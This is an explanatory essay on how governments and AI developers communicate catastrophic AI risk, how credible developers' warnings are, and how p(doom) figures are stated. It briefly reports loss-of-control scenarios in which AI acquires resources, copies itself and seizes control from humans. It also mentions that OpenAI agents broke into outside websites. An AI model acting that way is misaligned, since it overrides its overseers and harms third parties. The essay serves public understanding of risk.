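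Far less of this appears in the National Risk Register, in which the government tells the public and local planners about the emergencies it takes most seriously. For a pandemic or a failure of the electricity grid, officials describe a reasonable worst case and rate its likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, they classed AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does damage gradually, and gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. For the 2025 edition, they moved chronic risks into a separate publication. AI may well worsen other emergencies in the register, such as cyberattacks, but neither edition has an entry for people losing control of an AI system, a possibility Sunak described on television less than three months after the 2023 edition came out.

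### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. The United States declined to back the final text, according to *Time* magazine.

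The writers disagreed among themselves about the catastrophic risks they had to describe. On loss of control, they first define the scenario and then explain what the evidence does and doesn't show. Current systems lack the abilities that such an outcome would require, but they are improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. The writers then give the range of expert opinion on likelihood, from those who find the scenario implausible to those who think it likely enough, or severe enough, to need attention now. They don't average these opinions or give a probability of their own.

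Governments are more specific about biological weapons, where the evidence is more direct. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying the tests found that the models would help, and a careless reader might take it as proof of either danger or safety.

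The International AI Safety Report presents experts' disagreements without settling them, so no side can complain that its view was suppressed. But a reader who learns that some experts find a scenario implausible and others find it likely may suppose that the two camps are equally large, or conclude that nobody knows anything and stop worrying. The report is addressed to policymakers and makes no recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. It gives citizens an honest account of the disagreement but little help in deciding how worried to be.

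### China and the European Union

Trump told Americans in posts in September that Xi had promised to do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". Chinese officials had been giving warnings about AI. The day before Trump's posts, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI endangered national security and that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order. He singled out American models for their hacking abilities. This warning about rivals gives Chinese readers a reason to support their own government's AI programme.

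Chinese technical bodies have discussed loss of control more directly. The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a standards committee in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A short section for ordinary users advises them to choose reputable products, protect their personal information and keep children from becoming addicted, but none of this advice would help if AI did try to seize control.

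Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction in her annual address in September 2023. By February 2025, at a summit in Paris, she was speaking mostly about investment and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. The preamble to the EU's AI Act still lists risks from weapons, from models that copy themselves and from unintended problems of control, but the people most likely to read it are lawyers and compliance staff.

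All four governments have acknowledged catastrophic risk in writing, usually in more detail to companies or other states than to citizens. The British institute comes closest to an exception, because anyone can read its results. The United States differs from the others because its president has publicly denied the risk that his own officials are studying.

### Reasons for optimism and for warning

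Officials who play down the danger have three main reasons. The first is growth. Trump expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution, and if he is even partly right, delay would deprive people of income and medical treatments. The second is rivalry with China. Clayton argues in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical ability and that the United States must stay ahead of them. The third is that a country that slowed down alone might lose its influence over how others build the technology without making anyone safer.

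These two arguments are serious reasons for running a risk, but they don't show that the risk is small. A government could accept both and tell its citizens that it was gambling on their behalf, which might be the candid thing to say.

The remaining reason, doubt about the scenarios themselves, does bear on the size of the risk. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, some qualified researchers find loss of control implausible, and Amodei himself thinks the fears of 2023 were exaggerated. An official could therefore fairly say that the danger is speculative and that policy should wait for better evidence. "Hoax" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the people giving the warnings know they are false. Hubinger and Bengio may be mistaken, but there is no good evidence that they are lying, so Trump's statement was over-reassuring.

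Officials also have reasons to warn the public, because people who know about a danger can press for safeguards and judge whether their government is doing enough. A warning also protects the official's credibility if something goes wrong. British ministers lost theirs after insisting that beef was safe during the BSE epidemic. But warnings can serve officials' own interests too. A security minister who describes a foreign threat may get a larger budget, and a prime minister who hosts a summit on a grave danger looks like a statesman.

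### Practical advice

None of these governments appears to have told the public what to do about a severe AI risk in particular. The US government's Ready website has instructions for a nuclear explosion, a pandemic and a cyberattack. The British government's Prepare website recommends keeping bottled water, tinned food and a torch, and the European Commission has urged households to be able to manage for 72 hours without help. These preparations would be useful if criminals used an AI model to shut down the electricity grid, but not if humans permanently lost control of AI. Nobody has explained to the public that the advice applies to an AI-enabled attack on the grid.

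The omission is partly reasonable, since individuals can do very little about most of the scenarios. In the encryption case, the NSA gave network operators a list of steps, from removing outdated methods to isolating systems they could not fix. Most of the fixes will reach ordinary users through software updates, so a sentence telling them to install updates promptly would have covered much of what they could usefully do.

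## Why warnings from developers are doubted, and what makes them credible

People who sell a dangerous product usually insist that it is safe. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warn that theirs could kill everyone, while continuing to build it and raise money for it. Some listeners treat the warning as an admission, and so as strong evidence that the danger is real. Others suspect that the companies benefit from giving it.

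### What developers might gain

Developers may benefit from their warnings because the warnings work as advertising. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction helps to sell the technology, "intentional or not". It suggests to investors that they have paid for the most powerful technology in history, and to customers that the product can handle routine office work. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may also be real. But his own study of more than seventy AI commercials, which found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, suggests a limit to the argument. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, some company would presumably have used it in an advertisement by now. The argument fits investors better, since they are paying for what future models might do.

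Some critics suspect that developers' warnings are attempts at regulatory capture, in which a company uses regulation to protect itself from competition. In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He repeated the charge in August 2026. He thinks Anthropic wants strict rules that only it could easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. He thinks such companies use questionable studies to frighten politicians into shutting out open models, which anyone can download and run (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack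 fears for regulatory capture*).

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies that keep their models closed stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. Amodei replies that a developer that has released a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can no longer withdraw access or repair the safeguards. His point is correct but also convenient for Anthropic, so readers can infer little from it about his motives.

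In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both discussing a slowdown just as they prepared to sell shares. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that the talk "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public that was turning against AI.

Others suspect the warnings are a diversion. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said in the same report that the real danger is present harms such as lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that existential risk was again drawing attention away from dangers like military AI, which already kills people. This criticism is probably right about surveillance and war. It is less convincing about hacking, because Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of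 his main reasons for slowing down. An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also found that reading about extinction did not reduce people's concern about present harms.

Doom scenarios may also help with hiring. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that they help the companies "recruit certain types of folks" (*Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*). But this would work only if the recruits believed the scenarios, and some of those recruits now run safety teams.

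The remaining explanation is that the developers believe their own warnings. Alexander (2026) defends this view most fully in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and calls the cynical accounts "clearly false".

### What they said before they had a product

If developers had invented the danger for profit, we would not expect them to have worried about it before there was any profit to make. Alexander's best evidence that they did is an October 2013 conversation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei took part while he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, two years before OpenAI was founded and more than seven years before Anthropic was.

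Alexander exaggerates in saying that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" back then. On several points in 2013, Amodei was the optimist. In a summary published by MIRI (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, imagines an AI that is built to increase the number of smiling faces and fills the universe with them. Amodei found such a failure implausible. He also thought it should not be too hard to inspect the inner workings of an AI that only answered questions. In the MIRI transcript, he doubts that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could see how its perception worked. The record shows that he took the subject seriously when he had nothing to gain, and that he has become more worried since.

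By 2017 Amodei was on OpenAI's safety team and feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. Alexander, citing a *New Yorker* article, writes that Hedley remembers OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly asking how the company could raise more money and win. If that memory is accurate, at least one executive did not see safety cooperation as a way to beat competitors.

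Sam Altman's early warnings are harder to separate from his financial interests. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was not founded until that December, but he already ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June he said AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He made the remark just after investing in such a company.

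These statements show that the fears didn't originate with the 2026 share sale. The sale could still be a reason for repeating them so loudly that year, and Marcus's complaint was about the timing.

Alexander also points to people outside the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio too, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had worked at Google until 2023. Still, the companies evidently did not make up the worry by themselves, although this does not establish whether any particular company shares it.

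### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence used education as his example in 1973. An employer can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it much harder to finish.

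As a made-up example, suppose that 100 AI companies sincerely fear a catastrophe and another 100 are strategic, saying whatever helps their business. If 90% of the sincere companies issue public warnings, and 70% of the strategic ones do too because warnings bring attention and influence, there will be 90 sincere warnings and 70 strategic ones. Someone who hears a warning should then become only slightly more confident that the company is sincere, going from 50% to 56% (90 out of 160).

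Now suppose that each company has a finished model it could sell. Sincere companies have a 50% chance of withholding it and strategic ones a 10% chance, because withholding loses money. Fifty sincere companies and ten strategic ones hold back, so a company that withholds its model has an 83% chance of being sincere. A company that releases its model has only a 36% chance of being sincere, so the sincere companies that release theirs look worse than they deserve.

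How strongly an act indicates sincerity depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A warning is 1.3 times as likely from a sincere company as from a strategic one, and withholding is five times as likely. An expensive act that both kinds of company would perform equally often would not be evidence of sincerity.

Real companies don't divide neatly into two types. Amodei may fully believe what he writes in his essays and also know that they help Anthropic. But the example still shows how to weigh each piece of evidence, by asking how much more likely a worried company is to produce it than an unworried one.

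On this test, Anthropic's June 2026 offer of a conditional pause gave little evidence of sincerity, because Daily Sabah reported that the condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. A sincere company that feared losing to careless rivals would make that offer, but so would a strategic one that expected never to have to pause.

### Resignations and employee letters

Employees who resign can give up a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let former staff keep their shares, but Kokotajlo's refusal is still evidence of his sincerity because he made the decision before he knew that.

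It is harder to tell how much money Jacob Coxon gave up by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. Alexander thinks it was probably millions. Bode (2026) notes in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that Coxon had worked there for only four months, so most of the shares he left behind were ones he had yet to earn. These could still have been worth a lot. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Even if that total includes the seven founders, who have more than $20 billion each, the other employees hold up to about $17 million each on average. A junior newcomer would have expected less, and could probably find another well-paid job.

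Coxon resigned because he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His resignation shows what he believes, but it is poor evidence that either company acts on its warnings. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked at both companies and had little reason to flatter his former colleagues.

Employees usually risk less by signing a letter. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which mentioned human extinction and asked companies to stop punishing criticism. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They evidently thought signing openly would be a serious risk, and anonymity spared them most of it. Employees risk even less when they sign a letter asking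 for something their chief executive has already publicly called for.

Outsiders who criticise developers can also have their own motives. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, released a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its commitments. They include Nobel laureates and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also a co-founder of the rival developer xAI and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models.

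The main commitment in dispute dates from 2023, when Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. This could have forced it to pause while its rivals carried on. The promise required little of Anthropic while its models were too weak to reach those levels. In February 2026, when keeping it was likely to become a burden, Anthropic dropped the part that bound it regardless of what others did. A strategic company would have done this, but a sincere one might have too if it expected less careful rivals to take the lead, so the change is evidence against Anthropic's sincerity but not proof that it was insincere.

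### Lobbying and political spending

Sacks's accusation implies that the companies lobby for rules that would hurt their competitors. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The total is uncertain, since Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' own filings to $5.79 million and attributes the gap to their different accounting methods.

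The topics the companies declared are weak evidence of their motives. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations, safety oversight, and legal protection for competitors who share information. Anthropic's long list included export controls, children's online safety and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. A company could have submitted either list because it wanted protection from competitors or because it feared a catastrophe.

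Campaign spending is more informative because it shows which side a company is on. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). The group gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a race for Congress. Leading the Future, a rival group with links to OpenAI, attacked Bores, who lost. OpenAI and Anthropic issue similar warnings, yet money connected with them went to opposite sides of that race. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that favours AI regulation, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

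Sacks could reply that $40 million is a cheap way to obtain helpful rules, and for Anthropic it is less than half a day's revenue. The content of the rules is a better test of his accusation. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers. It burdens Anthropic and spares most start-ups, so it would be an odd way to hold them back. Support for a ban on powerful open models would be much stronger evidence for the accusation.

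Anthropic's critics also disagree about whether it wants too much regulation or too little. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* attacks a draft federal bill, which Anthropic supports, for letting regulators step in only above the levels of harm used in SB 53. Zeteo says this permits a model to kill up to 50 people. That description is unfair, because other laws still cover smaller disasters. A bill could be too weak to prevent a catastrophe and still burden rivals, but someone who makes both accusations needs to identify the clauses that would have those effects.

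### Paused training and withheld models

Withholding a model is the closest real counterpart to the costly act in the example. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but kept back the largest version for fear of misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later. Because OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, it gave up little revenue, and it gained a lot of attention, so a strategic company might well have done the same.

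Anthropic had far more to lose in 2026. HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant’s Worst Enemy—Itself* reports that Amodei told investors the company had held back a new model that year, putting sales at risk to protect the public. But he was speaking to people he wanted to buy Anthropic's shares. He also said that safeguards were the limit on how fast Anthropic could deploy its models. A model without working safeguards is arguably unfinished, and businesses routinely delay unfinished products even when they see no catastrophic risk. A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but it may still use the model internally, as Anthropic did with the one disclosed in its August risk report, and keep much of the benefit.

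When ABC News asked what OpenAI stood to gain from its warnings, a spokesperson cited a pause in the training of its most advanced models. A company that pauses risks losing ground to close rivals. But OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into outside websites, when legal risk alone would have given any company reason to consider stopping. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission has since demanded information about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

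Explanations like these raise the chance that a strategic company would hold back too. Suppose that unfinished safeguards and fear of lawsuits lead 60% of the sincere companies in the illustration to withhold their models, and 40% of the strategic ones. Withholding a model then raises the chance that a company is sincere to only 60%, not much more than a warning does. A delay is better evidence if outsiders can confirm that the model was finished, that customers wanted it and that no court or regulator was about to intervene. So far the public has mostly had to rely on the companies' word for all three.

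Going public may have made delayed releases more informative but less common. Legal experts told NPR that pressure from the share price could affect decisions such as whether to postpone a risky release. A trust that appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors is supposed to resist such pressure, but the company's seven founders can dissolve it if they all agree and win a majority of the shareholders' votes.

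Warnings may also harm the developers who issue them. Sacks's ally Baker complains in Fortune that Amodei has fed the public's dislike of AI, which feeds opposition to data centres. If he is right, the warnings hurt the business they are supposed to promote, which makes them a little more credible. Investors seem less troubled, since Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But nobody knows what the price would have been without the warnings.

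### Reassurance from people who want growth

People who dismiss the danger often have interests of their own. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander mentions, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. ABC News reports that Trump's deals with AI companies have tied the economy more closely to their success, and AI has driven much of America's recent growth. Meta, which says little about extinction, spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Much of that spending presumably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

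The same arithmetic applies to officials. If an official who thinks the danger is small calls it small with probability 0.9, and one who thinks it is serious but wants growth does so with probability 0.7, the reassurance again raises the chance that the official believes it only from 50% to 56%. Trump has called the danger a hoax designed to help China, but a president who wanted growth might say that whatever his advisers told him. His later admission that AI has "some bad elements" is a weak warning, but it is better evidence of his views because it works against his interest.

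It is hard to design a reassurance that would hurt a developer if it were false. A developer could agree to pay for any damage its models cause, even if nobody proved it was at fault. If it believed its models were safe, it would expect to pay very little. This works for harms such as a power cut or a leak of bank records, but not for a catastrophe, because the damage would exceed everything the company owns, or for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim compensation. A developer could more usefully let hostile experts test its models and publish whatever they found. Governments could likewise publish their own test results before announcing that there is nothing to worry about.

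### Motive and truth

Even a perfect test of sincerity would not show whether AI is dangerous, because people can be sincerely wrong. The 83% in the illustration is only the chance that a company means what it says. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that Silicon Valley spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that its leaders now seem to believe it themselves. If so, a resignation that costs someone millions is good evidence that they believe the myth, but much weaker evidence that the technology is dangerous.

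The opposite error is to treat a selfish motive as proof that a warning is false. A locksmith profits from fear of burglary, but he may still be right that the back door doesn't lock. Even if Anthropic wants rules that hurt its rivals, its models could still help someone build a weapon. LeCun's charge that the companies rely on questionable studies is more useful than his charge about their motives, because other researchers can check a study.

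A developer's motive for warning about AI matters most when outsiders cannot check the warning. Insiders have seen unreleased models and failed tests that the public has not, so their worry, if sincere, is some evidence of danger. Once independent testers can examine the same models and publish the results, it matters much less whether Amodei wrote his essays out of fear or to sell shares.

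## How uncertain and disputed probabilities are put into words and numbers

A sincere, well-informed speaker can still leave listeners unsure what a warning means, especially if it gives the probability of something that has never happened. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimated a "greater than 10%" chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. The resignation post that prompted his estimate drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

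### Probability without a frequency

Most everyday probabilities come from counting. An insurer knows how many drivers of a given age crashed last year, and a doctor may know how many patients in a thousand reacted badly to a drug. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe this way, because none has happened. Their absence so far is also weak evidence of safety, since the systems that Hubinger fears do not exist yet.

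His figure is a personal probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes that something will happen. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. In a passage quoted in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes any numerical probability, even in a weather forecast, as "a construction based on personal or collective judgements". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that probability does not exist. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, argues that he was denying only that it is an objective property of the world.

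On this view, personal probabilities are legitimate, but some have much better grounds than others. In FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, Spiegelhalter says he might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads even if a shady character had just produced it, but he would feel more justified if he had examined it himself.

Hubinger's statement therefore shows how confident he was, but little about how he reached that view. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that he was giving a personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he later called the risk from today's models low. "Greater than" sets no upper limit, so his estimate could have been 11% or 60%.

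Events are unlikely to show whether he was right. Suppose that a pessimist gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance, an optimist gives it 1%, and a listener finds them equally credible. The pessimist therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the optimist gives it 99%. If humanity survives, the listener's confidence in the optimist should rise only from 50% to about 52%. Rain forecasts are easier to test, because one can check hundreds of them and see whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance. Extinction forecasts can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecasts afterward.

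Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks researchers should stop publishing probabilities for existential risk from AI. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), he argues that people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, though no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. Gold would prefer researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about government policy in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they complain that "pseudo-quantification" makes speculation look respectable.

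Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that people who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. He discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. The engineers' rough number was far closer, although they had no large trials to draw on. Their estimate shows that judgement can produce a useful number. But they knew the machine well, and nobody has built a superintelligence, so the example gives little reason to trust any particular number about AI.

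Gold is right that a bare figure suggests more knowledge than exists. But without it, readers would not have known whether Hubinger was worried about a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance.

### What a listener needs

To use such a number, a listener needs to know what event it refers to, what period and conditions it covers, how much other experts disagree, and what it is based on. Most public estimates come without most of this information. The table sets out five of them, taken from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), its companion article on the extinction debate, Financial Express, and the introduction to a series of lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

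| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none reported | none reported |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | none reported |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom" | none reported | none reported |
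| Paul Christiano | about 50% | AI takes over | none reported | people build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

These estimates are usually called p(doom), but people use "doom" to mean different things. Axios explains that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Christiano wrote in September that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, which allows that they might not. His 50% estimate for a takeover could therefore be consistent with Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction.

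Christiano's estimate assumes a certain level of care. He hopes the world will be more careful than that, though he expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. A figure given without such a condition includes the speaker's guess about how carefully companies and governments will behave, and a computer scientist may be no better at predicting that than anyone else.

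Experts also disagree widely. Yann LeCun considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". An average can hide this disagreement. If two experts say 50% and three say 0.1%, the mean is about 20%, although none of them believes anything close to it, and the median is 0.1%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The choice of experts also affects the result. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers will probably give a high figure even if everyone answers honestly.

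Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess". Inside an AI company, according to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe with the next generation of aircraft. A speaker who has very little idea of the probability could convey this better with a wide range, such as 1% to 50%.

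Hubinger could have made a fuller statement in a short paragraph. To use invented details, he might have written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone by September 2036 at 10% to 30% if development continued at its present speed. He could have added that estimates from colleagues he respected ranged from 1% to 60%, and that his own was a judgement based on how current models behave in tests, not a calculation.

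### Changing the period

A risk of 2% a year comes to about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.98, so the chance of getting through ten is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, which leaves a 0.18 chance of disaster. A speaker can quote the annual figure to calm people or the fifty-year figure to alarm them without saying anything false.

Converting a ten-year probability into a yearly one this way assumes that the risk is the same every year. For AI it probably isn't, because the danger could stay close to zero until someone builds a much more capable system and then rise steeply. Hubinger's 10% over a decade works out at about 1% a year, but that average could be badly wrong for 2027 or 2035.

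The time period can also change when an estimate is repeated. Business Today reports Hubinger's estimate as "within the decade" in one passage and "within the next decade" in another. If "the decade" ends in December 2029, a 10% chance by then implies about 27% over ten years at the same annual rate. In the "within the decade" passage, the cause is also given as misaligned AI, which would exclude people using AI to kill everyone on purpose.

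### "Very unlikely", "low" and "cannot rule out"

People interpret words like "likely" and "unlikely" very differently, according to research cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* calls such words treacherous. In 1961, American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba roughly a 30% chance of success. The report that reached President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and he went ahead with the invasion.

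Some institutions define words for probability with numerical ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of up to 10%, and American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Under either definition, someone who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction could tell the public that AI was very unlikely to kill everyone. Few newspapers would have reported that statement, although it expresses much the same belief as Hubinger's.

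The meaning of "low" depends on what is at stake. A 1% chance of a headache from a pill is low, but a 1% chance of a crash on each flight would put any airline out of business. When a system card rates a catastrophic risk as "very low" without giving a number, a reader cannot tell whether the developer means one in a hundred or one in a million.

"Cannot rule out" is vaguer still, because it fits any probability above zero. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review, states that human extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out", which would be true even if the probability were one in a billion. Axios reported Hubinger's "greater than 10%" as a "non-zero chance", which left out nearly all the information in the estimate.

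A low risk estimate can also mislead if the argument behind it is weak. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the claim. They studied part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The conclusion had seven supporting components, so 95% confidence in it required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 70%. This assumes that the components are independent and must all hold, so an argument with several separate lines of support could give higher confidence.

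Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and is 95% sure of its reasoning. Suppose also that the chance is one in a hundred if the reasoning is wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

### When precaution is worth the cost

People often don't need to agree on a probability before they can decide what to do. Price's rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, which he shortens to "big bang, low bar". In the form of an inequality, a precaution is worth taking when

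p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, L is the loss the disaster would cause, r is the share of the risk the precaution removes, and C is what the precaution costs.

Suppose that independent testing of AI models would cost $50 billion over ten years and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that destroys $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. If the probability of the catastrophe is 2%, the expected benefit is 0.02 × $100 trillion × 0.1, or $200 billion, which is four times the cost. The testing breaks even at a probability of 0.5%. People who put the probability at 2% and at 20% should therefore both support the testing, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it.

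The same probability can justify one precaution and not another. A pause that removed the same share of the risk as the testing, but cost $5 trillion in lost income and delayed medicine, would break even only if the probability of catastrophe were 50%. The share of risk a precaution would remove is often as uncertain as the probability, and public arguments about p(doom) mostly leave it out. If the testing removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, its break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

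For extinction, the probability needed to justify the testing is much lower still. At $10 million a life, a little below the figure American regulators use, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. The testing would then be worthwhile at a probability of about one in 160,000.

Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But AI has no obvious unit equivalent to a flight, and one in 10 million per model, per year and per century are very different standards.

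### Whether a tiny probability could justify anything

If the loss is large enough, the inequality seems to justify any precaution against any imaginable danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the number of victims until the expected loss exceeds the money in your wallet.

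Price answers that the problem hardly arises for AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This answer works only if those claims have some basis, which Gold disputes. Price also argues that the burden of proof is uneven, since wrongly dismissing a real danger would do so much harm. In the testing example, a critic who accepted the other figures would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the catastrophe won't happen, so finding it implausible isn't enough.

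*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* offers a stricter test for acting on a small probability of a vast loss. One should be able to defend a lower limit for the probability and an upper limit for the loss, and should look for other hypotheses that would matter as much or more. The mugger fails this test because he gives no reason to put the chance above any particular number, and because another stranger could threaten the same massacre if you do pay. Applied to AI, the test requires advocates of a pause to consider that slower progress might leave people without a defence against a pandemic, or let a less careful country take the lead. Such dangers reduce the share of risk that a pause removes, and could even mean that a pause increases the total risk.

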